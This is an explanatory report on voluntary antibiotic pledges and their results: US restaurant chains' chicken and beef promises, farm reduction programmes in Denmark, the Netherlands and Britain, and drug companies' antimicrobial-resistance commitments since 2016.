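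### The rise in 2024

Antibiotic sales for use in chickens then rose 79% in one year, to roughly their 2017 level. They were still about half their 2016 level, but the rise reversed most of the decline since the label change.

The retreats by Tyson and Chick-fil-A are unlikely to have contributed directly to the change in these figures, which cover only medically important drugs, because the companies' new standard still excludes those drugs. Looser promises could have contributed indirectly, for instance if companies became less careful in general, but there is no direct evidence of this.

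The industry blames disease for the rise in antibiotic use. USPOULTRY (2025) reports that veterinarians used tetracyclines against the bacterial infections that follow avian metapneumovirus, "but with limited efficacy". It also says that an increase in gangrenous dermatitis, a bacterial skin disease, raised penicillin use by 27% between 2019 and 2024 and lincomycin use by 15% between 2020 and 2024. Roach told CIDRAP that it was hard to see how the virus could account for a rise of almost 80%.

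The industry's own data do not settle the dispute. Antibiotic sales for chickens reported by the FDA rose by roughly 80% between 2020 and 2024, far more than farm use of penicillin or lincomycin. Tetracyclines given in drinking water could make up much of the difference, which would fit the industry's account. USPOULTRY reports that tetracycline use has risen substantially since 2023, largely because of infections that followed the virus, but it does not say by how much. Some of the extra drugs may also have gone to the 13% of chickens outside the survey, or been bought and not used.

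Even if disease was the main cause, the rise shows how little the promises cover. A company with a sick flock can treat it with tetracycline and sell the meat to a buyer that has made no such promise, so total use can rise even if every restaurant keeps its promise. The EU's methane rule for imports has the same weakness.

### Testing the labels

Restaurants and shoppers cannot see whether an animal received antibiotics, so they depend on what suppliers tell them. The USDA must approve claims such as "raised without antibiotics" before companies can print them on packaged meat, but it has relied mainly on paperwork from producers.

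In 2022 Lance Price, a microbiologist at George Washington University, and two colleagues published a test of those claims in the journal *Science*. They tested urine from 699 cattle at one slaughterhouse, all destined for sale as "raised without antibiotics". At least one animal tested positive for antibiotics at 42% of the 33 feedlots that supplied the cattle. About 15% of the cattle in the programme came from a group with at least one positive animal. One of the three researchers ran the company that made the test, and a single slaughterhouse may not be typical.

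The USDA then did its own tests on livers and kidneys from 189 cattle, again from the "raised without antibiotics" market, at 84 slaughterhouses in 34 states. The results, published in August 2024, showed antibiotic residues in about 20% of the samples. The department had no stake in a testing company and sampled much more widely, so its result makes the earlier one considerably more credible.

A positive result does not prove fraud, since a feed mill can mix up a delivery or a feedlot can lose track of a treated animal. The tests may also miss cases. An animal's body gradually clears a drug, so cattle given antibiotics months before slaughter could easily test negative.

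The USDA said it would act against companies that made false claims. It also revised its guidelines to encourage, but not require, companies to test animals and hire outside certifiers. These results concern labelled beef, which a regulator oversees. Restaurants' promises about their beef supply have no equivalent check, and none of the chains has published test results for its own suppliers.

### The beef promises in 2026

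McDonald's is the best-documented case. In 2018 it made an unusual promise to measure antibiotic use in its beef supply around the world and then set targets to reduce it. Campaigners and animal health experts praised the announcement. CIDRAP's *Groups urge McDonald's to honor antibiotics commitment* reports that the company still had no reduction targets more than a year after its deadline for setting them, and that a coalition petitioned it to honour the commitment. Later in 2022 McDonald's instead published "responsible use targets", which restrict how farmers use the drugs but do not commit the company to reducing the total amount used. Its policy that year barred habitual use for preventing disease except in narrowly defined situations. An update in 2025 restated the goals and gave no figures on progress.

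Taco Bell reported that by the end of 2022 it was buying about 15% of its beef from sources that used fewer antibiotics. This does not mean that antibiotic use fell by 15%, and the company has not said whether it achieved a 25% cut by 2025. Subway says on its website that all the chicken it serves is raised without medically important antibiotics, but the site gives no such detail for beef or pork.

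In August 2026 FACT and two other groups concluded that McDonald's, Subway and Taco Bell had all failed to meet their commitments, after checking websites and public statements and asking the companies directly. The New Lede's *Major fast food chains may still be sourcing beef raised with antibiotics* (2026) notes that the report does not prove that the companies backed away from their pledges, because it treats missing evidence as failure. Subway and Taco Bell might have made progress without announcing it, but a company that had met such a target would have good reason to say so, and most companies that stopped reporting on absolute 2020 climate targets would have missed them. The evidence is stronger for McDonald's, because the company replaced the target it had promised.

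The campaigners had once been able to meet with all three companies, but one campaigner told The New Lede that the companies had recently stopped responding to requests for updates. No law or contract backed the beef promises, so the campaigners could do little except publish another report, and the restaurants had already withstood several.

Cattle numbers also fell for three years up to 2024, according to Roach in CIDRAP's *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year*. A shrinking herd makes it harder for a chain that needs a lot of beef to reject suppliers. Food companies elsewhere have similar trouble with cost. In the latest Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare, a yearly assessment, 60 of 149 global food companies had promised to end routine preventive use of antibiotics. Its director told Food Ingredients First that companies struggle to get and keep a higher price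 for meat from better-kept animals.

Chipotle, which sells a lot of beef, nevertheless received grades in the A range from 2015 to 2024. The grades are based largely on its policies, but they at least show that a large chain can maintain a strict public commitment on beef for a decade. Chipotle has built its brand around how farmers raise its meat, so it would lose more than McDonald's by dropping the promise.

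## Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom: farm targets with the law in reserve

American restaurant chains could not check how their suppliers used antibiotics, and the FDA still has no national record of which farms use them or why. Denmark has recorded veterinary prescriptions for each farm since 2000. The Netherlands started about a decade later, and most British pig and poultry producers now share their records through trade bodies. Antibiotic use in livestock has fallen by more than half in all three countries, and farmers and veterinarians made much of that reduction before a law required it. But Danish and Dutch farmers had far more reason than British ones to expect a law if they failed to cut their use.

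### Denmark gives up growth promoters

Danish veterinarians used to make money by selling the drugs they prescribed. In 1995 Denmark limited their profit on these sales to 5–10%, according to *Mastitis Control and Intramammary Antimicrobial Stewardship in Ireland*, a review that uses Denmark as a model. That year farmers could also start signing voluntary advisory contracts, under which one veterinarian visits a farm often and the farmer gets easier access to medicines in return. DANMAP, the national monitoring programme, recorded that sales of antibiotics for treating animals fell from about 90 tonnes in 1994 to about 48 tonnes in 1996. Denmark tightened its rules on preventive prescriptions around the same time, so the profit limit was not the only cause.

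Growth promoters were a separate problem because farmers bought them in feed, without a prescription. One of them, avoparcin, is closely related to vancomycin, which doctors reserve for serious hospital infections that resist other drugs. Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995, after researchers found vancomycin-resistant bacteria in animals fed the drug, and banned a second growth promoter, virginiamycin, in January 1998.

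Within weeks the farming industry began to give up the remaining growth promoters voluntarily. Producers of chickens, cattle and older pigs stopped first, and the industry stopped giving growth promoters to young pigs by the end of 1999. Farmers who kept using them in older pigs had to pay a charge for each animal. Farmer-owned cooperatives slaughtered most Danish pigs, which also made a common rule easier to enforce.

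The industry kept this promise. Danish farms used about 116 tonnes of growth promoters in 1994, 12 tonnes in 1999 and practically none after that. The European Union banned four more growth promoters in 1999 and the last remaining ones in 2006, so Danish farmers were up to six years ahead of the law. However, the Danish government had already banned two of the drugs, and farmers had good reason to think it would ban others.

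A panel convened by WHO reviewed the results in 2002 and estimated that stopping growth promoters had raised the cost of producing a pig by about 1% and had cost chicken producers almost nothing. More piglets had diarrhoea after weaning, and farmers bought more antibiotics to treat it. Sales for treatment rose back to about 94 tonnes by 2001, slightly above their 1994 level. Total use was still less than half what it had been in 1994, when growth promoters made up more than half of the total.

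Resistance also fell. In 1995 about 73% of samples of one gut bacterium from Danish chickens resisted vancomycin-type drugs, and by 2000 only 6% did. In pigs the figure stayed at around 20% for years after the avoparcin ban, then fell to 6% once farmers also stopped using tylosin as a growth promoter. The same bacteria often carried genes for resistance to both drugs, so tylosin use had kept the vancomycin-resistant ones alive. Banning one drug can therefore achieve little if farmers keep using another.

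Danish animals received 87.46 tonnes of antibiotics in 2024, according to DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025). That is about 118 tonnes less than in 1994, and almost all of the difference comes from ending the use of antibiotics to promote growth. Denmark uses about as much antibiotic for treatment as it did thirty years ago, though it now produces many more pigs.

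### The yellow card

By 2009 Danish use had climbed back to about 130 tonnes, mostly for pigs. The government responded in 2010 with the yellow card, a limit on how much antibiotic each pig farm may use, and made the advisory contracts compulsory for larger herds. The authorities could set a limit for each farm because the national database, VetStat, already recorded the herd, drug and age group for every prescription.

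The authorities convert a farm's prescriptions into daily doses per 100 animals. If, to use invented numbers, the limit for newly weaned piglets were 20 doses per 100 piglets a day and they spent seven weeks in the unit, a farmer could treat every piglet for nearly ten days and stay within the limit. A farmer whose average over several months is too high gets a warning and a deadline to cut use. Those who miss the deadline face closer supervision at their own expense, and eventually may have to keep fewer pigs. Since 2016 the calculation has counted each dose of a drug that is critical for human medicine as several doses, so switching to a more powerful drug no longer helps a farm avoid a warning.

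Antibiotic use in Danish pigs fell by about a quarter between 2009 and 2011. The limit applied only to the heaviest users, but other farmers had reason to stay well below it, and some cut their use before any farmer had received a card. This is good evidence that the threat worked, because the industry had known for years that its antibiotic use was rising and had not reversed the trend.

Denmark had less success with a softer target, set by politicians in 2018, to cut antibiotic use in pigs by 8% by the end of 2023. The industry missed it, and a new political agreement moved the deadline to 2027. Use then rose for three years in a row and reached 74.88 tonnes in 2025, 2% more than in 2024 and above the 2018 level, according to *Svineproduktionens løftebrud fortsætter* (2026), a press release from the Danish animal welfare group Dyrenes Beskyttelse. The group accused the industry of breaking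 its promise again.

The government then issued an order tightening the binding limit, which lowered the yellow card threshold by 20% from the start of 2026 (3tres3, *Denmark to significantly lower antibiotic use limit in pigs*, 2025). In the invented example, the farmer could now treat every piglet for just under eight days. Bønløkke (2026), in *L&F Sektor for Gris*, reports that antibiotic use in pigs fell in the first nine months of 2026 and that the industry now expects to meet the 2027 target a year early. The forecast is the industry's own, but the figures behind it come from VetStat. If the fall continues, the stricter limit will have achieved within a year the reduction that a political target failed to produce in seven.

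Inspectors also use the database to choose which farms to visit. In autumn 2024 the Danish food authority inspected 50 pig herds with high antibiotic use and found breaches in 22 of them, and it penalised more than half of the 20 pig veterinarians it checked (Ipsen, *Fødevarestyrelsen fandt regelbrud i 44 procent af kontrollerede grisebesætninger*, 2026). About a third of the farmers had ignored their veterinarian's instructions, and 22% received warnings that routine use is illegal (Világgazdaság, *Antibiotikum botrány*, 2026). On 44% of the farms, more than 95% of piglets had received antibiotics in their first week of life. Veterinarians had prescribed most of these early treatments, so the treatments were not necessarily illegal. Because the authority chose farms with high use, the results are weak evidence about typical farms, but they show that a strict law and a complete database do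 not guarantee careful use.

### The Netherlands sets a number

Banning growth promoters does not always reduce antibiotic use. The EU's 2006 ban applied in the Netherlands, but use there remained high, according to *A Review of the Effectiveness of Current US Policies on Antimicrobial Use*. Many Dutch farms probably continued the same use under a different label, as critics feared American farmers would do.

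Two discoveries made antibiotic use on Dutch farms politically difficult. In 2005 researchers found that many Dutch pigs carried a strain of MRSA, a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics, and that it had spread to farmers, their families and veterinarians. The government set up a taskforce, and in 2008 the main livestock sectors signed agreements to use antibiotics more responsibly, but without strict reduction targets. Then researchers found that much of the chicken in Dutch shops carried bacteria with ESBLs, enzymes that break down many penicillins and related drugs.

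The government then set its own targets for reducing antibiotic use from 2009 levels. The *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion*, a review by the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, notes that these targets were "not evidence-based". Nobody had calculated how far use had to fall to bring resistance down to a safe level, and the targets did not distinguish between sectors or types of antibiotic. The government had chosen round numbers because it needed to act quickly. The targets were still useful, since round numbers are easy to check.

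| Year | Target (compared with 2009) | Sales (tonnes) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | | 495 | |
| 2011 | −20% | 338 | −32% |
| 2013 | −50% | 217 | −56% |
| 2015 | −70% | 206 | −58% |
| 2023 | | 117 | −76% |
| 2025 | | about 113 | −77% |

Farmers met the first two targets comfortably and the third about five years late. The figures for 2009 and 2013 come from *A summary index for antimicrobial resistance in food animals in the Netherlands*, those for 2011 and 2015 from the Dutch government's monitoring reports, the figure for 2023 from WUR's *MARAN 2024 decline in antibiotic resistance in animals is levelling off*, and the latest percentage from Blik op Nieuws' *Antibioticagebruik in veehouderij verder gedaald*.

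### Comparing each farm with the others

In 2010 the Netherlands set up an independent body, now called the Netherlands Veterinary Medicines Institute (SDa), to define what counts as high antibiotic use. It has set thresholds for individual farms since 2011, and it compares farms by how many days a year their animals could be under treatment.

Suppose a farm has 50,000 kilograms of pigs on an average day and each year buys 5 kilograms of a drug that works at 10 milligrams per kilogram of animal per day. That is enough to treat 500,000 kilograms of pigs for one day, or the whole herd for 10 days a year. If the farmer switches to a stronger drug that works at 2 milligrams, 1 kilogram will treat the herd for the same 10 days. The farm's use has fallen by 80% by weight but has not changed in treatment days. National sales in tonnes cannot show this difference, which is one reason to measure farms'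 use in treatment days.

A farm above the threshold has to cut its use, with its veterinarian's help. SDa also compares veterinarians by how likely the farms they serve are to exceed the threshold. Without this, a veterinarian who prescribed generously could attract clients from stricter colleagues. However, in Denmark, use varies widely between farms that share a veterinarian, while each veterinarian prescribes much the same to a given herd from year to year, according to DTU National Food Institute's *Antibiotic Use and Resistance in Danish Pig Production* (2026). Some of a veterinarian's apparent generosity may therefore be due to unhealthy pigs on the farms they serve.

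Benchmarking needs complete records, and Dutch farmers had to supply them. Christianne Bruschke and Frouke de Groot, two officials at the Dutch agriculture ministry, describe the policy in *Make science evolve into a One Health approach* as self-regulation combined with public surveillance and enforcement, with compulsory registration of all antibiotic use in central databases. From 2013 the law also required veterinarians to test bacteria for resistance before using the drugs most important for human medicine, and from 2014 it restricted when farmers could give antibiotics themselves.

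It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall was voluntary. Almost three quarters of the fall to 2025, or 278 tonnes, came between 2009 and 2013, before the 2014 restrictions. But registration was compulsory for most of that time, and the government had already shown that it would set targets when the sectors did not. *The Next Step to Further Decrease Veterinary Antibiotic Applications* credits both compulsory and voluntary measures. Use fell slowly under the 2008 agreements, which had no numerical target, and quickly under the later targets, though public alarm over contaminated chicken had also grown.

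Progress has slowed since, and some farms have made little. WUR's *We aim to reduce the number of structural high-volume users of antibiotics* (2024) describes farms that stay above the threshold year after year. The number of veal farms with high use has stopped falling, so in September 2026 the government and the veal industry agreed to halve it between 2026 and 2032. The industry had already announced its own goal of a 50% reduction from 2022 levels by 2032. Use in meat chickens unexpectedly rose by almost 25% in 2025, after falling by 80% since 2011. The poultry industry is still looking for the cause.

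Resistance has followed antibiotic use, but unevenly. *Monitoring antimicrobial resistance trends in commensal Escherichia coli from livestock* found that the share of *E. coli* resistant to several types of antibiotic rose in Dutch livestock between 1998 and 2009. Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Antibiotic use in livestock farming decreases, but not everywhere* reports that ESBL-producing *E. coli* in chickens has since fallen considerably, while resistance in *Campylobacter* has barely changed.

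### Britain leaves it to the industry

The British poultry industry started early, in 2011, when the British Poultry Council, whose members produce most of the country's chicken and turkey, began an antibiotic stewardship programme. The programme collected members' data and ended their use of the most advanced cephalosporins. By the council's own figures, it cut total antibiotic use by about 70% between 2012 and 2016.

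Other sectors acted after an official review of antibiotic resistance led by the economist Jim O'Neill. His final report, in May 2016, urged countries to set targets for farm use. The government set a national target of 50 mg/PCU by 2018, down from 62 in 2014, and asked each sector to set its own. An industry alliance called RUMA (Responsible Use of Medicines in Agriculture) set up a task force of farmers and veterinarians, which published the first sector targets in October 2017. Pig farmers, for example, promised to cut use from about 278 mg/PCU in 2015 to 99 by 2020.

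The unit mg/PCU means milligrams of antibiotic sold per "population correction unit", which is one kilogram of livestock. Total livestock weight is estimated by multiplying the number of animals by a standard weight. If a country produces a million pigs with a standard weight of 65 kilograms, and its farmers buy 6.5 tonnes of antibiotics, the figure is 100 mg/PCU. Like a company's emissions per unit of output, it can fall while the total rises.

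The official series changed in 2025 to a new measure in mg/kg, which uses weights closer to those of real British animals and so gives lower numbers. The Veterinary Medicines Directorate's *Public and animal health benefit from record low sales of veterinary antibiotics* says the trends are the same, and the figures support this. Between 2014 and 2022, sales fell by 59% on the old measure, according to CIDRAP's *Sales of veterinary antibiotics for food-animals hit new lows in UK*, and by 56% on the new one. The table uses the new measure, from *UK-VARSS 2024 Highlights*, with the 2025 figure from EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026).

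| Year | Sales (mg/kg) | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.0 | |
| 2015 | 32.5 | |
| 2016 | 22.9 | O'Neill review; national target |
| 2017 | 19.3 | First sector targets (October) |
| 2018 | 17.9 | |
| 2019 | 18.7 | |
| 2020 | 18.7 | Deadline for first sector targets |
| 2021 | 17.4 | |
| 2022 | 15.7 | |
| 2023 | 15.9 | |
| 2024 | 15.6 | New regulations (May) |
| 2025 | 15.9 | |

Since May 2024, regulations in Great Britain have banned the routine use of antibiotics on farms and their use to make up for poor hygiene or husbandry. Northern Ireland follows EU rules. Sales were the same in 2025 as in 2023, the last full year before the regulations, so the whole fall in sales came before the ban. Of the three countries, the UK provides the strongest evidence of what an industry can do voluntarily.

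But the timing also weakens the case that the sector targets caused the fall. About two thirds of the fall to 2025 had happened by the end of 2016, ten months before the task force published them. Sales fell by almost 10 mg/kg in 2016 alone. The poultry programme, the O'Neill review and the government's national target are more plausible causes of that drop. Farmers may also have been reacting to the prospect of a stricter EU law, which the European Commission had proposed in 2014, when Britain was a member. The sector targets may still have helped to prevent a rebound. The pig industry narrowly missed its first target, reaching 105 mg/PCU in 2020, then beat it the following year.

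In Britain, commercial pressure achieved some of what the law achieved elsewhere. Red Tractor, the farm assurance scheme whose logo most supermarkets look for, required pig farmers to record their antibiotic use in a shared electronic database. Farmers who refused would have had trouble selling their pigs.

The UK has weaker data on farm antibiotic use than Denmark or the Netherlands. The government gets sales figures from drug companies, but figures on use come from sector bodies, which collect them voluntarily, remove farm names and pass on the totals (Broadfoot 2026, *Antibiotic use data collection in UK and Europe*). Coverage is above 85% in most sectors but low for beef cattle and sheep. EU countries must by law collect data on use in cattle, pigs and chickens.

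In 2025, antibiotic use fell by 11% in pigs and 18% in meat poultry, yet total sales rose by 2%. Either other animals received more antibiotics, or farmers and veterinarians bought drugs they had not yet used. Cattle and sheep are the obvious animals to check, but they are also the ones with the least data.

British campaigners think that progress has stalled. The Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics' *UK achieves small reduction in farm antibiotic sales in 2024* pointed out that sales had barely changed since 2022 and that use in pigs had risen by 19%. A fall in pig use in 2025 reversed about two thirds of that rise. FarmingUK's *UK pig antibiotic use down 72% in a decade* (2026) puts the latest level at 77.2 mg/PCU. Resistance shows a similar pattern, with the share of *E. coli* from pigs, chickens and turkeys that resisted several types of antibiotic falling from 57.7% in 2014–15 to 26.6%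 in 2023–24, then rising to 29.0%. The government's report warned against treating one rise as a trend.

### Zinc oxide

Pigs are most likely to need antibiotics just after weaning, when they switch from milk to solid food and often get diarrhoea. Danish weaned piglets received 43.75 tonnes of antibiotics in 2025, 58% of the total given to pigs in Denmark. For years farmers prevented much of this diarrhoea with large doses of zinc oxide in feed. The EU ended this use in June 2022 because zinc builds up in soil and may itself favour resistant bacteria, and Britain also withdrew it.

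Zinc oxide may have hidden some of the need for antibiotics, so critics can argue that some of the earlier progress came from replacing one problem with another, but it cannot account for much of a national fall of 50% or more. Antibiotic use in Danish and British pigs rose after farmers lost zinc oxide, but researchers at DTU estimate that its loss raised use in Danish weaner herds by only about 5%, or roughly 2 tonnes a year out of almost 75 tonnes for all pigs. Two fifths of the herds managed without zinc oxide and without any increase in antibiotics.

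Danish farmers also produce more piglets than they used to, which explains much of the rise in their antibiotic use, according to DTU National Food Institute (2024). Denmark exported about 16.8 million live pigs in 2025, mostly piglets bound for farms in Poland and Germany. These piglets have already been through their riskiest weeks, and the antibiotics they needed then count in Danish statistics, so Polish and German farms could appear to use less partly for that reason. Moving pigs between owners also seems to be harmful in itself. DTU found that pigs that changed owners between weaning and fattening received about a third more antibiotics than pigs that did not.

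### Easy gains, animal welfare and imports

All three countries started with a lot of antibiotic use that was easy to cut, such as mixing drugs into the feed of healthy animals. Each then found the remaining use harder to reduce, as the flattening of the Dutch and British figures suggests. Sales across the EU also rose by 5% in 2024, according to 3tres3's *EU* (2025). But some of the remaining use is avoidable. A quarter of Danish pig herds use six times as much per kilogram of pig as the quarter that use least, and some conventional herds use almost none. Part of the difference must come from diseases that farmers cannot simply choose to avoid, but a gap this large leaves a lot of room for improvement.

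Farmers sometimes argue that strict limits would leave sick animals untreated. This is a real risk, because a limit like the yellow card counts necessary and careless treatments alike. RUMA made a similar point about British sectors whose use rose in response to outbreaks in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise*. Dyrenes Beskyttelse replies that the industry makes pigs ill by weaning them too early, breeding for large litters and crowding them in barns, and then cites their welfare to defend the drugs. Danish organic pig farms, which wean later and let pigs outdoors, use 7% as much antibiotic as conventional ones, and Sweden, which has stricter welfare rules, uses about a quarter as much as Denmark.

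These comparisons support the campaigners' view of what is possible, but organic pork costs more, and a farmer who changed alone would bear a cost that competitors did not. None of the three national programmes required farmers to change how they keep animals. They reduced antibiotic use mainly within the existing system, which may help explain both why the industries cooperated and why the declines in use have slowed.

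Consumers also eat imported meat, which their national programme does not cover. Bacteria in Danish chicken meat show little resistance, but DTU's 2024 monitoring found imported meat a concern. If stricter rules make home-produced meat more expensive, shops may import more from countries with weaker rules. The country's figures would then improve even though resistance in the meat its people eat had not fallen. The EU's ban on antibiotic growth promoters also applies to meat from outside the EU, but inspectors cannot tell from the meat whether antibiotics were used to speed growth.

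### How far the three agree

| Programme | Who set the goal | Who measured | What the state held in reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish growth promoters, 1998 | Farming industry | National monitoring programme | More bans like the two it had already imposed | Kept, up to six years before the last EU ban |
| Danish pig target, 2018 | Politicians | Prescription database | A lower yellow card limit, used in 2026 | Missed in 2023; industry expects to meet the 2027 target early |
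| Dutch targets, 2011–2015 | Government | Independent institute, using compulsory records | Laws that it introduced in steps | First two met, third about five years late |
| British sector targets, 2017 | Industry-led task force | Government for sales, trade bodies for use | A future EU law, then the 2024 regulations | Fall already well under way; mostly held since |

In all three countries, antibiotic use fell fastest within a few years of a shock, when farmers faced a numerical target or limit that officials might enforce, and then levelled off. In Denmark and the Netherlands, agreements or targets without consequences for individual farms did little. The Dutch agreements of 2008 contained no strict targets, and Denmark did not back its 2018 goal with a new limit until 2026. Both governments could tighten the rules quickly because they already knew how much each farm used.

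Britain is the exception, because its industry cut use by more than half with no farm limits and no compulsory records. Some of that fall may have happened anyway. CIDRAP's *Veterinary antibiotic sales nearly halved in Europe* (2022) reports that sales for livestock fell by nearly half across 25 European countries between 2011 and 2021. The fall came while the EU was preparing a law, in effect since January 2022, that bans preventive treatment of whole groups of animals. British farmers may have done better than average, but they started from a lower level than the Dutch and faced the same prospect of regulation until 2020. Since then British law has allowed preventive group treatment in exceptional cases, which EU law does not. If antibiotic use in Britain and its neighbours now diverges, the difference will give some indication of how much the threat of EU law mattered.

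## Drug companies' pledges on antibiotic resistance since 2016

The drug companies that pledged in 2016 to fight antibiotic resistance promised to invest in new antibiotics, which doctors would then try to use as little as possible. This was harder than what farmers did in Denmark, the Netherlands and Britain, where they could cut their antibiotic use quickly because much of it was easy to avoid. Several large drug companies have since cut their antibiotic research. The companies have made more progress on a cheaper promise, to control the waste from their factories.

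### What the companies signed

In January 2016, 85 companies and nine industry associations launched a declaration on antimicrobial resistance at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By April the number of companies had risen to 98, according to the *Declaration by the Pharmaceutical, Biotechnology and Diagnostics Industries on Combating Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016), which the O'Neill Review on AMR hosted on its website. The signatories committed to encouraging more careful use of antibiotics on farms and elsewhere, increasing investment in research, and supporting affordable access everywhere. American drug makers had already agreed to change the labels on their farm antibiotics. Any company could withdraw from the declaration at any time.

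In the Davos Declaration, the companies also called on governments to fund a "sustainable and predictable market" for antibiotics, as National Geographic reported at the time.

That September, 13 large companies presented a more detailed Roadmap and pledged to deliver it by 2020, according to *Leading Pharmaceutical Companies Present Industry Roadmap to Combat Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016), a press release from their international trade federation, IFPMA. The text, GSK's *Industry Roadmap for Progress on Combating Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016), includes the caveat that "the precise endpoints are not yet defined in all cases".

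| Area | Main promises in the Roadmap | Dates in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Collaborate with public researchers, support clinical trial networks, promote incentives such as lump-sum payments | None |
| Responsible selling | Review promotion and drop whatever conflicts with careful use; keep sharing data on resistance | End of 2017, for promotion |
| Access in poorer countries | Work with governments and others to remove supply and financing obstacles | None |
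| Clean manufacturing | Agree a common framework for antibiotic waste; set limits on discharges | Start applying the framework by 2018; limits by 2020 |

The companies did not promise a specific number of new drugs, amount of money or number of countries to supply. The industry then formed the AMR (antimicrobial resistance) Industry Alliance to see that signatories delivered and to measure their progress, so it was reporting on its own promises. The Alliance published its first report in January 2018, according to its description of itself on Populer.

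### Why a new antibiotic loses money

Patients usually need antibiotics for only a week or two, while someone with high blood pressure may take a drug every day for decades. Doctors also save new antibiotics for infections that older ones no longer cure, because heavy use would breed resistance to the new drugs too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $1 billion developing an antibiotic and that doctors give it to 10,000 patients a year at $5,000 each. The company earns $500 million in ten years, before manufacturing costs. To recover the $1 billion in that time, it would have to double the price or sell to twice as many patients, and treating more patients would speed up resistance to the drug.

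Two small antibiotic companies, Achaogen and Aradigm, went bankrupt, according to pharmaphorum's *Pharma-backed antibiotic fund makes first investments*. CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that several small firms failed even after the FDA had approved their drugs.

A pact among companies cannot solve this problem, because a company that keeps its antibiotic laboratory open loses money even if all its rivals do the same. In the advertising example, each of the two firms earned more if both held back, so they mainly needed to trust each other.

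### Who cut back

The best outside check on the companies comes from the Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that has assessed them since 2018. Its latest assessment, the *2026 Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark*, covers seven large research companies, ten makers of generic drugs and eight small firms. It scored the large companies on research, on manufacturing, and on access and responsible use. It scored the generic makers on the same areas except research, and the small firms on research alone. Each score is a percentage of the points available to that company.

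The table shows the seven large companies. Projects include both drugs and vaccines, but only for infections the Foundation considers a priority.

| Company | Overall score | Projects in 2026 | Research since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | 77% | 30 | Still by far the largest pipeline |
| Shionogi | 66% | 8 | The most innovative pipeline |
| Pfizer | 53% | 8 | Down from 13 projects |
| Otsuka | 44% | 4 | About the same size |
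| Johnson & Johnson | 41% | 5 | Down 64% |
| Sanofi | 38% | 3 | Down 50% |
| Merck (MSD outside North America) | 19% | 2 | Down 85% |

Together the large companies had 60 projects, down from 92 in the 2021 edition. Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson, Sanofi and Merck, all of which had signed the Roadmap, account for most of the fall. These four had about 46 projects in 2021 and 18 in 2026, calculated from the percentages. Johnson & Johnson stopped its infectious disease and vaccine research in 2023, and most of its remaining projects adapt a tuberculosis drug it already sells. The other three are working on vaccines or on new uses and forms of existing medicines. Of the large companies, only GSK, Shionogi and Otsuka are still developing innovative antimicrobials.

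Project counts don't measure how much a company spends on each project, but a fall this large is unlikely to be due to the counting method alone. Small firms have filled part of the gap, and six of the eight that the Foundation assessed have innovative medicines in development. In December 2025, GSK's gepotidacin and the small firm Innoviva's zoliflodacin won approval for gonorrhoea. They are the first new oral treatments for the disease in decades, as CIDRAP's *Report highlights ‘spots of progress’ in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics* (2026) reports.

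Whether the four companies broke their promise depends on which part of the Declaration one reads. The heading refers to increasing investment in research, but the commitment beneath it is to continue and extend collaboration with universities and public bodies. A company could do that while halving its own pipeline, so at best these four kept to the wording of the promise.

Signing the Roadmap is also a poor guide to performance. The six signatories in the table scored from 19% to 77%, while Aurobindo, which did not sign, scored highest among the generic makers, at 62%. The scores partly reflect how much companies disclosed, since Merck gave the Foundation only information that was already public.

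### The AMR Action Fund

In July 2020, more than 20 drug companies promised about $1 billion to a new AMR Action Fund, their main joint investment in research. The Fund buys shares in small companies with antimicrobials in clinical trials and aims to bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030. Split among 20 companies over ten years, $1 billion is about $5 million a year each. A German foundation, the European Investment Bank and the Wellcome Trust later added more than $140 million, according to The Pharma Letter's *AMR Action Fund raises additional $140 million toward addressing antimicrobial resistance*.

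The founders presented the Fund as a stopgap. Citeline's *Big Pharma’s $1Bn Antibiotic Development Fund Offers ‘Breathing Room’ For Reimbursement Fix* reports that they acknowledged the effort would be futile unless governments and insurers changed how they paid for antibiotics. When the Fund made its first investments in 2022, CIDRAP's *AMR Action Fund announces its first investments* described the hope that it would give policymakers more time.

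The AMR Action Fund's *How We Invest* lists 14 companies, some of them former holdings. One of the 14, Utility Therapeutics, won FDA approval in April 2024 for pivmecillinam, which treats urinary tract infections. The drug was new to the United States, but European doctors had prescribed it for decades, so calling it a "new antibiotic" is generous.

Two other candidates could reach patients by 2030. F2G's antifungal olorofim is in the last stage of clinical trials, and regulators have been reviewing an antibiotic from Venatorx. Even if both succeed, the Fund will share the credit with other investors. Its more recent investments will probably take longer. In 2026 it put £6 million into Centauri Therapeutics, whose lead drug had not yet been tested in people. The Fund can still meet its goal, though reaching two drugs would be easier than reaching four.

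### Selling and access

The companies promised to review their own marketing by the end of 2017, with no outside check. The Access to Medicine Foundation found that six of the seven large companies, all except Merck, now have good rules for dealing with doctors. But it found no significant progress since 2021 on sales practices that discourage overselling. Nearly half of the generic makers' public policies contain no specific provisions to keep dealings with doctors ethical.

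Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi have also ended their programmes for tracking resistance. The Roadmap committed companies only to "continue to share the surveillance data we generate", so a company that stops generating data can claim to have kept its word.

Companies usually have to register a medicine with a country's regulator before they can sell it there. The large companies have registered their products in an average of only 24 of the 113 low- and middle-income countries the Foundation covers, and generic makers have registered their off-patent medicines in an average of nine. The average for the large companies' patented medicines has risen from 11 countries to 16 since 2021.

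The companies serve children less well than adults. In 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, none of the companies has registered a child-friendly version of any of the antimicrobials assessed, although they have registered adult versions in ten of those countries. Other manufacturers may supply some of these markets. Since the Roadmap set no target for access, nobody can say whether the companies have kept their promise on it.

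### Antibiotics in factory waste

Wastewater from an antibiotic factory can carry traces of the drug into a river, where they favor resistant bacteria, as medicated feed does in an animal's gut. The AMR Industry Alliance has supported research to set discharge limits for individual antibiotics, the concentrations below which scientists expect no harm.

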